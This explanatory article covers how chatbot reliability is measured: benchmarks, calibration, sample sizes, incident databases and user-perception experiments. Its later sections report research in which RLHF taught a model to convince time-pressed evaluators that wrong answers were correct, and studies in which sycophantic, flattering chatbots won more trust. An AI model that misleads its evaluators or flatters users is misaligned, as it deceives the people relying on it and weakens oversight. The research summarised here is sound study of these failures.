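# Measuring how reliable chatbots are: user impressions, benchmarks, held-out tests and error audits

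## What chatbot reliability means and what measuring it requires

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots for help with homework, taxes, medical symptoms, contracts and emails, and wrong replies usually read as smoothly as right ones. Researchers, companies, public bodies and fact-checkers therefore try to measure how often the replies are good enough to rely on. Their figures are hard to compare because "reliable" covers several properties, and two people who both say they tested a chatbot may have tested different things.

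### The model and the chatbot

Each of these products contains a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text and produces new text in response to a prompt. The chatbot is the model plus everything the company has built around it. The company's software adds hidden instructions to each question a user sends. It may also add notes from earlier conversations, pick which version of the model handles the request, let the model search the web, and filter or reformat the result. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from question to displayed answer into nine layers, several of which no outsider can fully inspect. Companies generally do not even disclose the exact version of the model that produced a given reply.

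Most researchers bypass this machinery by sending prompts through an API, a programming connection that reaches the model without the rest of the consumer product and lets them choose some of the settings. This is cheaper and easier to repeat than typing questions into a website, but it tests only a component of what people use. The European Union's AI Act makes the same distinction. According to recital 97, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only once someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. Usage elsewhere is looser. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of official documents, describes the available definitions of "AI model" as sparse and fragmented. Since "Claude" and "Gemini" name both models and products, a reader who sees an error rate for either has to check whether the test was of the model or the product.

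### Reliability without a specification

Engineers define reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions", a definition that *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes from an international standard. Every part of this definition is clear when applied to a water pump, but "as required" is the first difficulty in applying it to a chatbot. Ordinary software fails when it departs from its specification. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that language models have no such specification.

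The gap matters least for a closed task, one with a single correct answer, such as giving the boiling point of ethanol or answering a multiple-choice exam question. A marker can compare the reply with a reference answer. A request such as "Write a firm but friendly letter to my landlord about the damp" has thousands of acceptable answers, and no single reference could represent them all. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), calls an evaluation open-ended when many responses could be correct. This is typically because the work does not divide into discrete tasks or because objective marking criteria are hard to write. The questions people put to a chatbot are open-ended too, since nobody fixes them in advance.

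The "time interval" needs replacing as well, because running hours mean little for a program that works only when asked something. The 2025 paper counts future tasks instead. With these changes, reliability means how often a chatbot gives acceptable answers over a stated range of uses, including when a question is repeated or slightly reworded. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) separates a model's capability ceiling, roughly whether it can get a task right at least once in several tries, from its reliability floor, whether it gets the task and its close variants right every time. A person who asks only once sees one of the model's possible answers and has no way of knowing whether it is a good one.

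### Five properties behind one word

"Acceptable" still bundles several properties together, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on another.

When people call a chatbot reliable, most probably have in mind its factual accuracy, the share of its statements that are true. Accuracy depends on place and date as much as on subject. If a woman in Cardiff asks what she will pay for a prescription, a chatbot that quotes the English charge is wrong, because prescriptions are free in Wales, but the same answer could be true for someone in Bristol. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a 2026 report from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, scores timeliness separately from factuality because a figure that was right last year may be wrong today.

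Consistency is separate from accuracy. A chatbot might tell one person that thawed raw chicken can't go back in the freezer, then tell another, who words the question differently, that it can. At least one of them has bad advice. Matching answers wouldn't have to be right either, because a chatbot can be wrong in the same way every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that average accuracy doesn't show how consistent a system is. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as editing code, but the argument applies equally to chatbots. Two chatbots could each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. If one fails on the same 20 every time, its users can learn which questions to take elsewhere. If the other fails on any question one time in five, its users can't learn from experience which answers to distrust.

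Calibration is the agreement between a chatbot's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. When a chatbot states 90% confidence, it should be right nine times in ten. To measure this, Rabanser and colleagues group answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a chatbot gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, then gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps are 10 points and zero, so the overall calibration error is 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

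A chatbot can have a small calibration error and still make many mistakes. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) stresses that a calibrated model can still be wrong. Calibration only means that its confidence matches how often it is right, and that confidence may not help users identify the wrong answers. For example, a chatbot that attached 70% confidence to every answer and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but users couldn't tell from its confidence which answers were wrong. In everyday use, chatbots often give no percentage, and people judge their confidence by their tone.

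Reliability also involves abstention, which means declining to answer or admitting that the answer is not known. Suppose a user asks when the village pharmacy closes on a public holiday, and the chatbot has found no page with the holiday hours. Telling the user to ring the pharmacy is better than guessing, though refusing to name the capital of France would be a nuisance. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (2026) treats refusal as a legitimate option and examines whether a system answers in the right places. An error count needs to be reported with a count of refusals, because a chatbot that declined every question would never state a falsehood.

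Errors also differ in severity. A plain error count treats a wrong oven temperature, which spoils a dinner, the same as a wrong dose of a child's painkiller, which may put the child in hospital. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the probability that a system breaks a set constraint by the average severity when it does. They keep the result out of their overall reliability score because a catastrophe in one case out of a hundred would barely change the average. They took the idea from safety engineering. Aviation regulators set a separate target for catastrophic failures, one per billion flight hours, and do not let good performance elsewhere offset them.

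### Four things a measurement needs

*A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes a template for evaluating AI systems, in which evaluators measure the amount of a concept in instances from a population. If any of these terms is left vague, it is unclear what the resulting number measures. For chatbot reliability, the template requires a defined range of uses, a sample drawn from that range, a rule for what counts as an error, and a trustworthy grader.

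A range of uses might be "health questions that adults in the United States put to the free version of a chatbot in English". Without some such limit, a chatbot's error rate depends on the mix of questions it is asked. A chatbot that gets 1% of spelling questions and 20% of local housing law questions wrong has an overall error rate of 2.9% if nine in ten questions concern spelling and the rest housing law, but 10.5% if the questions are evenly split. People may ask a chatbot anything, and what they ask changes with the news, the school year and the product itself, so there is no natural mix, and whoever measures reliability has to choose one and justify it.

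Researchers can't pick conversations at random from the companies' records, because those records are private and contain a lot of personal information. Many testers use existing questions, such as those from school exams, which have their own quirks. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of an exam that forbids calculators. Its questions will use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a chatbot that does well on them may not do well with awkward numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a worse mismatch, in which a team wants to know how often ordinary users meet stereotyping but samples from sessions where testers deliberately provoke the system. That team will greatly overestimate the rate.

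Conversation adds a further obstacle. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, observe that what a user types depends on what the system has just replied. Researchers therefore cannot simply feed the user's half of old conversations into a new chatbot, because a real person would have reacted differently to different answers. Simulated users are one way around this, though someone then has to show that the simulation behaves like people. (How many conversations a sample needs is a separate, statistical matter.)

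The error rule must be clear enough for two markers to apply it the same way. It has to settle, for example, whether "about two million people live in Paris" is wrong when the figure is nearer 2.1 million, and whether correct advice on a medicine counts as an error if it leaves out a dangerous interaction. For the tone of an email, there may be no general answer. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) centrally argues that acceptable tone depends partly on what the user needs, although factual correctness may have an objective answer. The usual compromise for open-ended tasks is a rubric, a written list of criteria for marking answers that have no single correct wording. A rubric makes the marking choices visible, but people can still disagree with them. Since users may ask anything, no rubric written in advance will cover every case.

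The marker may be an expert, a paid rater or a judge model, which is a language model that marks another model's answers. Wallach and colleagues recommend written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, then a pilot round to reveal disagreements. An expert in tenancy law cannot mark answers about chemotherapy, so a broad sample needs many kinds of expert or a judge model that covers every subject. Judge models are fast, cheap and better than other software at telling whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, but they are the same kind of system as the chatbots being tested. The International Network advises evaluators to check automated marks against human judgements on a representative sample.

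When a chatbot makes few errors, even a small rate of marking mistakes can greatly distort its measured error rate. Suppose 2% of answers are wrong, and the marker catches all of them but also flags 3% of the correct answers. The measured error rate is then about 5%, and most of the flagged answers are correct. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) gives the general rule that a reliability estimate is only as good as its reference and the inputs behind it.

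### The unit decides the number

Even when all four requirements are in place, the same set of marked answers can yield very different percentages. Consider a long answer, say a plan for a trip, that makes 40 separate factual claims. Suppose each claim is correct with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The claim error rate is 2%. The probability that all 40 are correct is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

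0.98^40 ≈ 0.45

If each claim in a 40-claim answer has a 98% chance of being correct, independently of the others, about 55% of such answers contain at least one error. An advertisement could cite 98% accuracy while a critic reported that more than half the answers were faulty, and both would be correct. The gap between the two figures grows with the number of claims. With five claims per answer, about 10% of answers would contain an error, while a conversation of five 40-claim answers would have less than a 2% chance of being error-free.

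Converting a claim error rate into an answer error rate requires knowing how the errors cluster. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. Claims within one answer often do not, since a chatbot that has confused two towns will get the hotel, the station and the museum wrong together. Suppose 1,000 answers contain 40 claims each, and 800 of the 40,000 claims are false, a claim error rate of 2%. If the false claims are concentrated in as few answers as possible, they fill 20 answers, and 2% of answers contain an error. If each false claim is in a different answer, 80% of answers contain an error.

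Refusals similarly make an error rate depend on which questions are counted. A chatbot that declines 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 of the other 80 wrong has an error rate of 8% per question asked and 10% per question attempted. Either figure is legitimate if it is labeled as per question asked or per question attempted.

### Benchmarks, held-out tests and error audits

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure and scoring rule. Bean and colleagues describe it as a task and a metric that together represent some wider ability. GSM8K, for instance, uses school word problems, scored by exact match with the right answer, to represent multi-step mathematical reasoning. Benchmarks are best suited to comparing systems on the same tasks under the same rules. It is less clear whether a score applies beyond those tasks. NIST's *New Report* of February 2026 distinguishes benchmark accuracy,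 which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the larger set of questions like them.

Public questions can end up in a model's training data, word for word or as close copies, which researchers call contamination. A held-out test set is a set of questions that evaluators keep from developers so that nobody can train or tune a system on them. It shows whether a system still scores well on questions it has had no chance to learn. NIST has launched a programme of this kind, which tests models on blind data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

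An error audit is a planned examination of a sample of a chatbot's answers, in which reviewers record the type and severity of each error. It measures how often and how badly a product goes wrong over a particular range of uses, which can be narrow. For their first report, Full Fact's reviewers marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions, from simple factual queries to voter ID and asylum support. The error count on those questions is useful to a British voter, but it is almost no help in estimating how often the same chatbots get spreadsheet formulas wrong.

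## What one user's own conversations can show

Most people, including specialists, judge a chatbot by their own conversations with it and by stories they hear from others. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or other technical people. Of the volunteers, 82% had "vibe-tested" models, which means trying them on one's own tasks and judging the answers informally, and 86% had used a model that felt very different from what its benchmark scores suggested. Their impressions may well have been right, but a personal impression rests on a sample of conversations, which limits what it can prove about the model.

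### Fifty clean conversations

Suppose a woman has had 50 conversations with a chatbot and found no errors. Assume for now that she would have spotted any error, and that an error in one conversation doesn't change the chance of an error in another. If a share p of all conversations contain an error, the probability that all 50 are clean is (1 − p)^50. If p is 2%, that probability is 36%, so her result would not be surprising. If p is 5%, it is still about 8%. It drops to 5% only when p reaches 5.8%, which statisticians conventionally take as the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval.

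For a run of n clean conversations, the limit is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a user has seen no errors in n conversations, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered the rule as a reminder to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, and advised using it for n above 30. Fifty conversations without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as about 6%, 300 with about 1%, and 3,000 with about 0.1%.

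The 6% is an upper limit, and the true rate could be much lower. The woman's chatbot might make an error in one conversation in a thousand, and she has no way to tell. The 95% means that if the rate were above 6%, fewer than one user in 20 would get a run with so few errors. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 6%. To put a probability on the rate itself, she needs a view of which rates were plausible beforehand. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends a simple Bayesian method for small tests. If she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, this method gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 5.7%, which is close to the 6% limit.

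Chance alone can also make people disagree about a chatbot. If 1,000 people each have 50 conversations with a chatbot that makes an error in 5% of conversations, about 77 people will see no errors and about 104 will see five or more. The first group will call the chatbot flawless, while the second will report errors in at least one conversation in ten.

### How many answers an estimate takes

Once some errors have turned up, the textbook 95% interval for the error rate is

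p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of answers with an error and n is the number of answers. Five errors in 100 answers give 5% plus or minus 4.3 points, or roughly 0.7% to 9.3%.

The formula breaks down for the small samples that individuals have. With one error in 20 answers, the lower end of the interval is −4.6%, and with no errors the interval has no width at all, as if the user were certain. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated tens of thousands of small tests and found that at n = 100 the supposed 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which NIST's *Confidence intervals* also sets out:

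(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For one error in 20 answers it runs from 0.9% to 24%, and for five in 100 from 2.2% to 11.2%.

The simple formula works well for large samples. It takes n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/E² answers to estimate a rate p to within a margin E. For a 5% rate and a margin of one percentage point, that is 3.84 × 0.0475/0.0001, or about 1,800 answers. A person who asks five questions a day would need a year to collect that many, and the company would probably have changed the model by then.

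Comparing two chatbots takes more. The number of answers needed from each is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which statisticians call 80% power. With these values, telling a 5% error rate from a 7% rate takes about 2,200 answers from each chatbot.

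| Aim | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within 3 points | about 200 |
| Estimate a 5% error rate to within 1 point | about 1,800 |
| Tell 5% from 10% | about 430 per chatbot |
| Tell 5% from 7% | about 2,200 per chatbot |
| Tell 5% from 6% | about 8,200 per chatbot |

Comparing two chatbots requires somewhat fewer questions if both are asked the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones. Even so, a user who switches chatbots can learn little in two weeks about whether the new one makes fewer mistakes, unless the difference is very large.

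All these numbers assume independent answers. But a user's questions are often related, and errors cluster across related questions as they do within a single answer, so 30 questions about one spreadsheet are not 30 independent trials. Statisticians can correct for this clustering, and the correction may be large. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing test results, cites work in which allowing for repeated answers to the same question made the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) more than three times larger. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, tripling it has the same effect as having a ninth as many independent answers. At that ratio, 1,800 related answers would be equivalent to about 200 independent ones.

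### What more conversations do not fix

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct bias in how the sample was selected. Users choose their own topics, so someone who uses a chatbot only to edit emails could have ten thousand good conversations without learning anything about how well it answers tax questions.

Users also choose how to word their questions. *LLM error rates*, a 2024 blog post by someone who had worked on language models, describes asking ChatGPT to add 1/3, 1/4 and 0.4. ChatGPT wrote out its working and reached the right answer, 59/60. When told to answer without explaining its reasoning, it gave the wrong answer, 1.0833. Two people who worded the same request differently could have formed opposite views of ChatGPT's arithmetic.

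The wording of a prompt can also change which of two models looks better. Itzhak and colleagues took 100 problems from a coding benchmark and had a model rewrite them to suit four invented users, from a beginner to an advanced developer. If only one of two answers contained working code, it won. Otherwise, judge models chose the answer that suited the user better. When answers were judged for the beginner, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 beat the much smaller GPT-OSS-20B in 3% of comparisons on the original problems, 6% after a neutral rewording, and 77% after the problems were reworded to suit the beginner. For the advanced developer, rewording the problems to suit that user lowered GPT-5.1's share of wins from 91% to 58%. The way the judge models chose may account for part of these changes, since a small check against human judges was inconclusive for the rewritten problems. Still, a review by someone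 who writes prompts differently may be a poor guide to one's own results.

Users also change what they ask. Suppose a man asks a chatbot 80 questions a month about recipes, of which it gets 2% wrong, and 20 about train times, of which it gets 30% wrong. Its overall error rate is 7.6%. After missing a train, he goes back to the railway's website for train times and asks the chatbot only about recipes, so the error rate he sees falls to 2%. He may think the chatbot has improved, when only his questions have changed. People who give up on a chatbot after an unlucky first week may underrate it, because they collect no further evidence that could correct their impression.

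Memory also makes a user's estimate of a chatbot's error rate unreliable. Someone trying to recall how a chatbot has done over the past year will think of the invented court case or the brilliant wedding speech long before the 40 adequate answers about washing symbols. Few people could say how many questions they asked, so their estimate rests on a distorted count of errors and a guess at the total.

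### Errors that nobody notices

The woman with 50 clean conversations was also supposed to spot every error. Suppose instead that users notice a fraction d of errors and never mistake a correct answer for a wrong one. Then

perceived error rate = d × true error rate

If a chatbot gets 10% of its answers wrong and users notice one error in five, its error rate will seem to them to be 2%. By the rule of three, if a user has 50 conversations and notices no errors, the upper limit on the rate of noticed errors is about 6%. If that user notices one error in five, the upper limit on the true error rate is five times as high, or about 30%.

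Unnoticed errors can reverse a ranking of chatbots. Suppose one chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, but its errors are fluent and plausible, so users catch only a fifth of them. Another is wrong 5% of the time, but its errors are clumsily written, so users catch three fifths. Users would then notice error rates of 2% and 3%, and the less accurate chatbot would seem more reliable.

Researchers have measured d, the share of errors a user notices, for particular tasks in experiments. A user cannot work it out from her own experience, because she cannot count the errors she missed. It is probably low for many everyday questions, since people often ask about things they do not know. Some errors also take time to surface. Bad advice on a tax return may look fine until the tax office writes a year later.

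Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial reports no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who pool trial results, recommends asking how many patients the investigators studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Most chatbot users look for errors only when an answer seems odd.

### Failures that circulate online

Shared stories add more selection bias, because people post and pass on answers that are funny, alarming or absurd. By 2024 the news had covered lawyers who submitted bogus legal briefs and Google's recommendation to put glue on pizza. *LLM error rates* argues that attention to the most spectacular failures is misleading because it hides how common quiet, mundane errors are. Viral screenshots can also make absurd answers look more common than they are.

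Screenshots of chatbot failures also don't show how many conversations the failures came from. Suppose people have a billion conversations a week with a chatbot, and one in a million produces something absurd enough to share. That makes 1,000 shareable failures a week. A rival with the same failure rate and a tenth of the use would produce 100, so it would seem to fail a tenth as often to anyone counting screenshots.

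Organised collections have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database gathers reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database as incomplete and unrepresentative, because the press favours surprising or controversial cases and the database includes only a small fraction of those, almost all in English. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a raw count depends on how readily people report incidents, how much they use the systems, and how often each use does harm, so an increase in the count may come from any of the three.

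The database entries do not all represent the same kind of thing. When Mengesha and colleagues searched for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, they found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six described individual people, three covered safety tests in which chatbots had given such replies, and three were composites, including one based on an OpenAI statement about numbers of users. The estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025, mainly because a few of the added entries each stand for many people. The increase therefore does not measure how much more dangerous chatbots had become. Measuring that would require knowing how many people turned to chatbots about suicide each year, and companies rarely publish such detailed usage data.

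### What drug regulators do with anecdotes

Medicines regulators have long faced this problem. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people, so regulators also collect reports from doctors and patients after a drug goes on sale. In the United States, such reporting is voluntary. The FDA, the country's medicines regulator, checks the reports for signs of new harms and publishes a list of drugs with possible problems. FDA's *Potential Signals of Serious Risks/New Safety Information* explains that listing a drug means the agency has identified a potential safety issue, not that it has concluded the drug carries the risk.

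Adverse event reports can reveal a possible harm, but the FDA tells users of its public database: "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports". openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* gives several reasons. Many events go unreported, publicity and a drug's time on the market affect who reports, and common drugs collect more reports because more people take them. Another FDA notice, quoted in the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, rules out using the data alone to track rates over time or compare products. People often draw both kinds of conclusion from chatbot anecdotes, for example when a wave of complaints convinces them that an update has made a product worse.

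Regulators use studies with a known number of patients to estimate how often a side effect occurs. The European Commission's guideline on medicine information forbids basing that frequency on reporting rates. If a reaction is known only from reports, the drug company must add up the participants in every study that could have detected it and apply the rule of three. With no cases among 3,600 people, the upper limit is 3/3,600, or one in 1,200, and the company labels the reaction "rare". The method is cautious, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make a reaction look more frequent than it is. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to start with a failure shown in a screenshot, ask the chatbot a few thousand comparable questions and count how many it gets wrong.

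### What anecdotes can establish

A single case proves that a failure is possible. If a company promises that its chatbot will never recommend a dose above the legal maximum, one genuine counterexample refutes the promise. The evidence has to include the whole conversation, since the user might have told the chatbot earlier to answer wrongly. If the failure is severe enough, one case may justify a fix before anyone knows how often it happens. Verified cases also give a minimum for the total number of failures.

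A small sample of answers can more easily show that a chatbot is unreliable than that it is reliable. In an example from NIST's handbook, an inspector finds four defective items among 20 from a production line, and the 90% confidence interval for the true defect rate runs from 7% to 40%. A user who checked 20 answers and found four wrong would have only a rough idea of the error rate, but good reason to think it was above 5%. If all 20 answers were correct, the error rate could still be 10%.

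An expert who repeatedly gives a chatbot the same narrow task can learn far more. A property lawyer, for example, might ask a chatbot to find the break date (the date on which a tenant may end the lease early) in 400 unrelated leases, then check every answer against the document herself. If she finds 12 mistakes, the error rate is 3%, with a Wilson interval of 1.7% to 5.2%. She knows the exact range of uses because the work is her own, and she misses almost no errors. For her purposes, this could well be better evidence than any published benchmark.

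Her figure might not hold for even a slightly different task. CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) reports that GPT-5 did slightly better than earlier models at establishing when, where and by whom a photograph was taken. But the investigative group Bellingcat found GPT-5 significantly worse than an older OpenAI model at working out a photograph's location. CJR advises newsrooms to design their own "fail tests" for the tasks they care about most.

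Anecdotes are also a good source of ideas for tests. Kelly and colleagues developed the categories of *Humanity's First Exam* by starting with failures that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions to measure them.

### Keeping records that count

A user can run a small test of a chatbot by keeping a log of her conversations, provided she sets the rules before seeing the answers. She first decides which questions to include, such as everything she asks about British welfare benefits, and what will count as an error. She then logs every question in that range, including the dull ones, because she needs the total to calculate an error rate and won't remember it.

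Each entry in a user's log needs the exact question, the full answer and anything said earlier in the conversation. It also needs the date, the product and subscription, the model or mode displayed, and whether web search and memory were on. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or tell whether the product has changed. Starting a new conversation for each question keeps a misunderstanding in one from affecting the next. Noting which questions belong to the same problem lets the user account later for errors that cluster within a problem.

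Checking the answers is the most important step, and a user who checks only those that look suspicious will miss the plausible errors. She could instead roll a die after each answer and check it whenever a six comes up, however convincing it seems. If she asks 600 questions in a year, she would check about 100 answers against an outside source, such as the government's benefits pages. She would record the source, the verdict and how much harm a mistake could have done, and count refusals and uncheckable answers separately. Asking some of the questions again, in a new conversation and in different words, would give her a rough idea of how consistent the answers are. If she is comparing two chatbots, she should ask both the same questions and, where possible, have someone hide which chatbot gave each answer.

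At the end of the year she might report that 4 of 100 randomly checked answers about benefits were wrong, with a Wilson interval of 1.6% to 9.8%. That range is still wide, but other people can add to her measurement. Eighteen users who kept the same kind of log on the same product and range of questions would together have the 1,800 answers needed for a one-point margin.

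## Experiments on whether people notice a chatbot's errors

Researchers measure how many errors people miss by showing them answers known to be right or wrong and recording which ones they believe. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) gave 122 adults in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation for each question. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

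The researchers compared these estimates with each model's internal confidence. A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, so a researcher can look up the probability it gave its chosen answer. The readers did not see this figure.

### Readers' confidence and the truth

Readers have a calibration error too, calculated in the same way as a chatbot's. Suppose they rate 100 answers as follows:

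| Readers' confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 20 points |
| 90% | 50 | 31 | 62% | 28 points |

On average, these readers were 76% confident, but only 55% of the answers were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy averages 21 points when weighted by the number of answers.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured discrimination, which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The readers in the invented example score 0.58 if ties count as half. The real readers did about as badly:

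| Model | Answers correct | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, readers | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 10.4 points | 26.4 points | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 50% | 15.4 points | 29.1 points | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 14.1 points | 16.5 points | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but little of that information reached readers through the explanations.

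The researchers' choice of questions probably explains some of the readers' overconfidence. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included an unusually large number of hard questions. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions in the experiment. A reader who gave every answer an 85% chance of being right would have matched the model's accuracy on the larger sample, but been 22 points too confident in the experiment. The readers' poor discrimination between right and wrong answers is harder to explain this way, because adding the same amount to all of a reader's ratings does not change it.

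All three models are old, and current models make far fewer mistakes on questions like these, so the 26-point error can't be used as an estimate for today's chatbots. The study is more useful as evidence about readers, who could barely tell a sound explanation from an unsound one when they didn't know the subject. With a better model they would see fewer wrong answers, but they would still lack the knowledge to recognise them.

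### Longer explanations

Steyvers and colleagues ran a second experiment with 179 other people, varying the length of the explanations and the certainty they expressed. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure".

Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare answers, and most confident in answers with long ones. But the explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination averaged 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers, a difference small enough to be chance. This is probably because the models chose an answer first and wrote the explanation afterwards, so wrong answers came with supporting arguments just as right ones did.

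### Training on human approval

Readers' tendency to trust convincing explanations could also affect how models behave. Companies often train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare or rate answers and the model is trained to give more of the kinds they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a persuasive answer from a correct one, the training will reward persuasive answers even when they are wrong.

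In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions or its solutions to programming problems. After a standard version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people that it had done them correctly. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems.

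The training reduced d, the share of errors that people notice, without reducing the error rate itself. A model trained this way would seem better to its users. The researchers hadn't instructed the model to mislead anyone, which makes the result more worrying for ordinary products. But the evaluators were short of time, and people with an hour to run a program would presumably catch more of its faults. The experiment shows that a common training method can have this effect, but not how large the effect is in current chatbots.

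### Warmth

Many chatbots are friendly as well as fluent. To test whether this friendliness matters, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each person, three of the chatbot's initial answers were right and three were wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The correct answer was bottlenose dolphins, but some people were shown Asian elephants as the chatbot's answer. About half the participants got a neutral chatbot. The others got the same answers rewritten with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

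The warm version roughly doubled the odds that a person would agree with a wrong answer, which would raise an even chance of agreeing to about two in three. The paper emphasises this result because it was statistically significant (p = 0.030) and the effect on agreement with correct answers was not (p = 0.057). However, the two effects were almost the same size, since the odds of agreeing with a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.9. A simpler reading is that warmth makes people agree more whether the chatbot is right or wrong, so it would do the most harm in a chatbot that is often wrong. Warmth had no significant effect on how many questions people answered correctly.

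Participants with more general trust in chatbots were more likely to choose the correct option when the chatbot was right and less likely to when it was wrong. For someone with an even chance of choosing correctly, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust would raise that chance to about 63% when the chatbot was right and lower it to about 41% when it was wrong. However, participants rated their trust after the task, so some may have trusted chatbots less because they had just caught one making mistakes.

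Participants could search the web at any time, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people opening ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never opening any. Opening more of these sites did not measurably improve accuracy. People who tended to consult other AI tools did better, but they had chosen to consult them and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

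### Flattery

Agreement with the user seems to affect judgement more consistently than tone does. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too much. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a personal dispute taken from Reddit, where users had judged the person to be in the wrong. Without knowing this verdict, participants read a reply that either endorsed the person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model set up either to endorse their actions or to question them.

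People rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the experiments that varied the model's behaviour while labelling it as AI, they trusted the flattering model's capability 6% to 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. In the live conversations, people who talked to the flattering model rated themselves 25% more in the right in the dispute and were 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other model. Participants often described the flattering models as "objective" or "fair".

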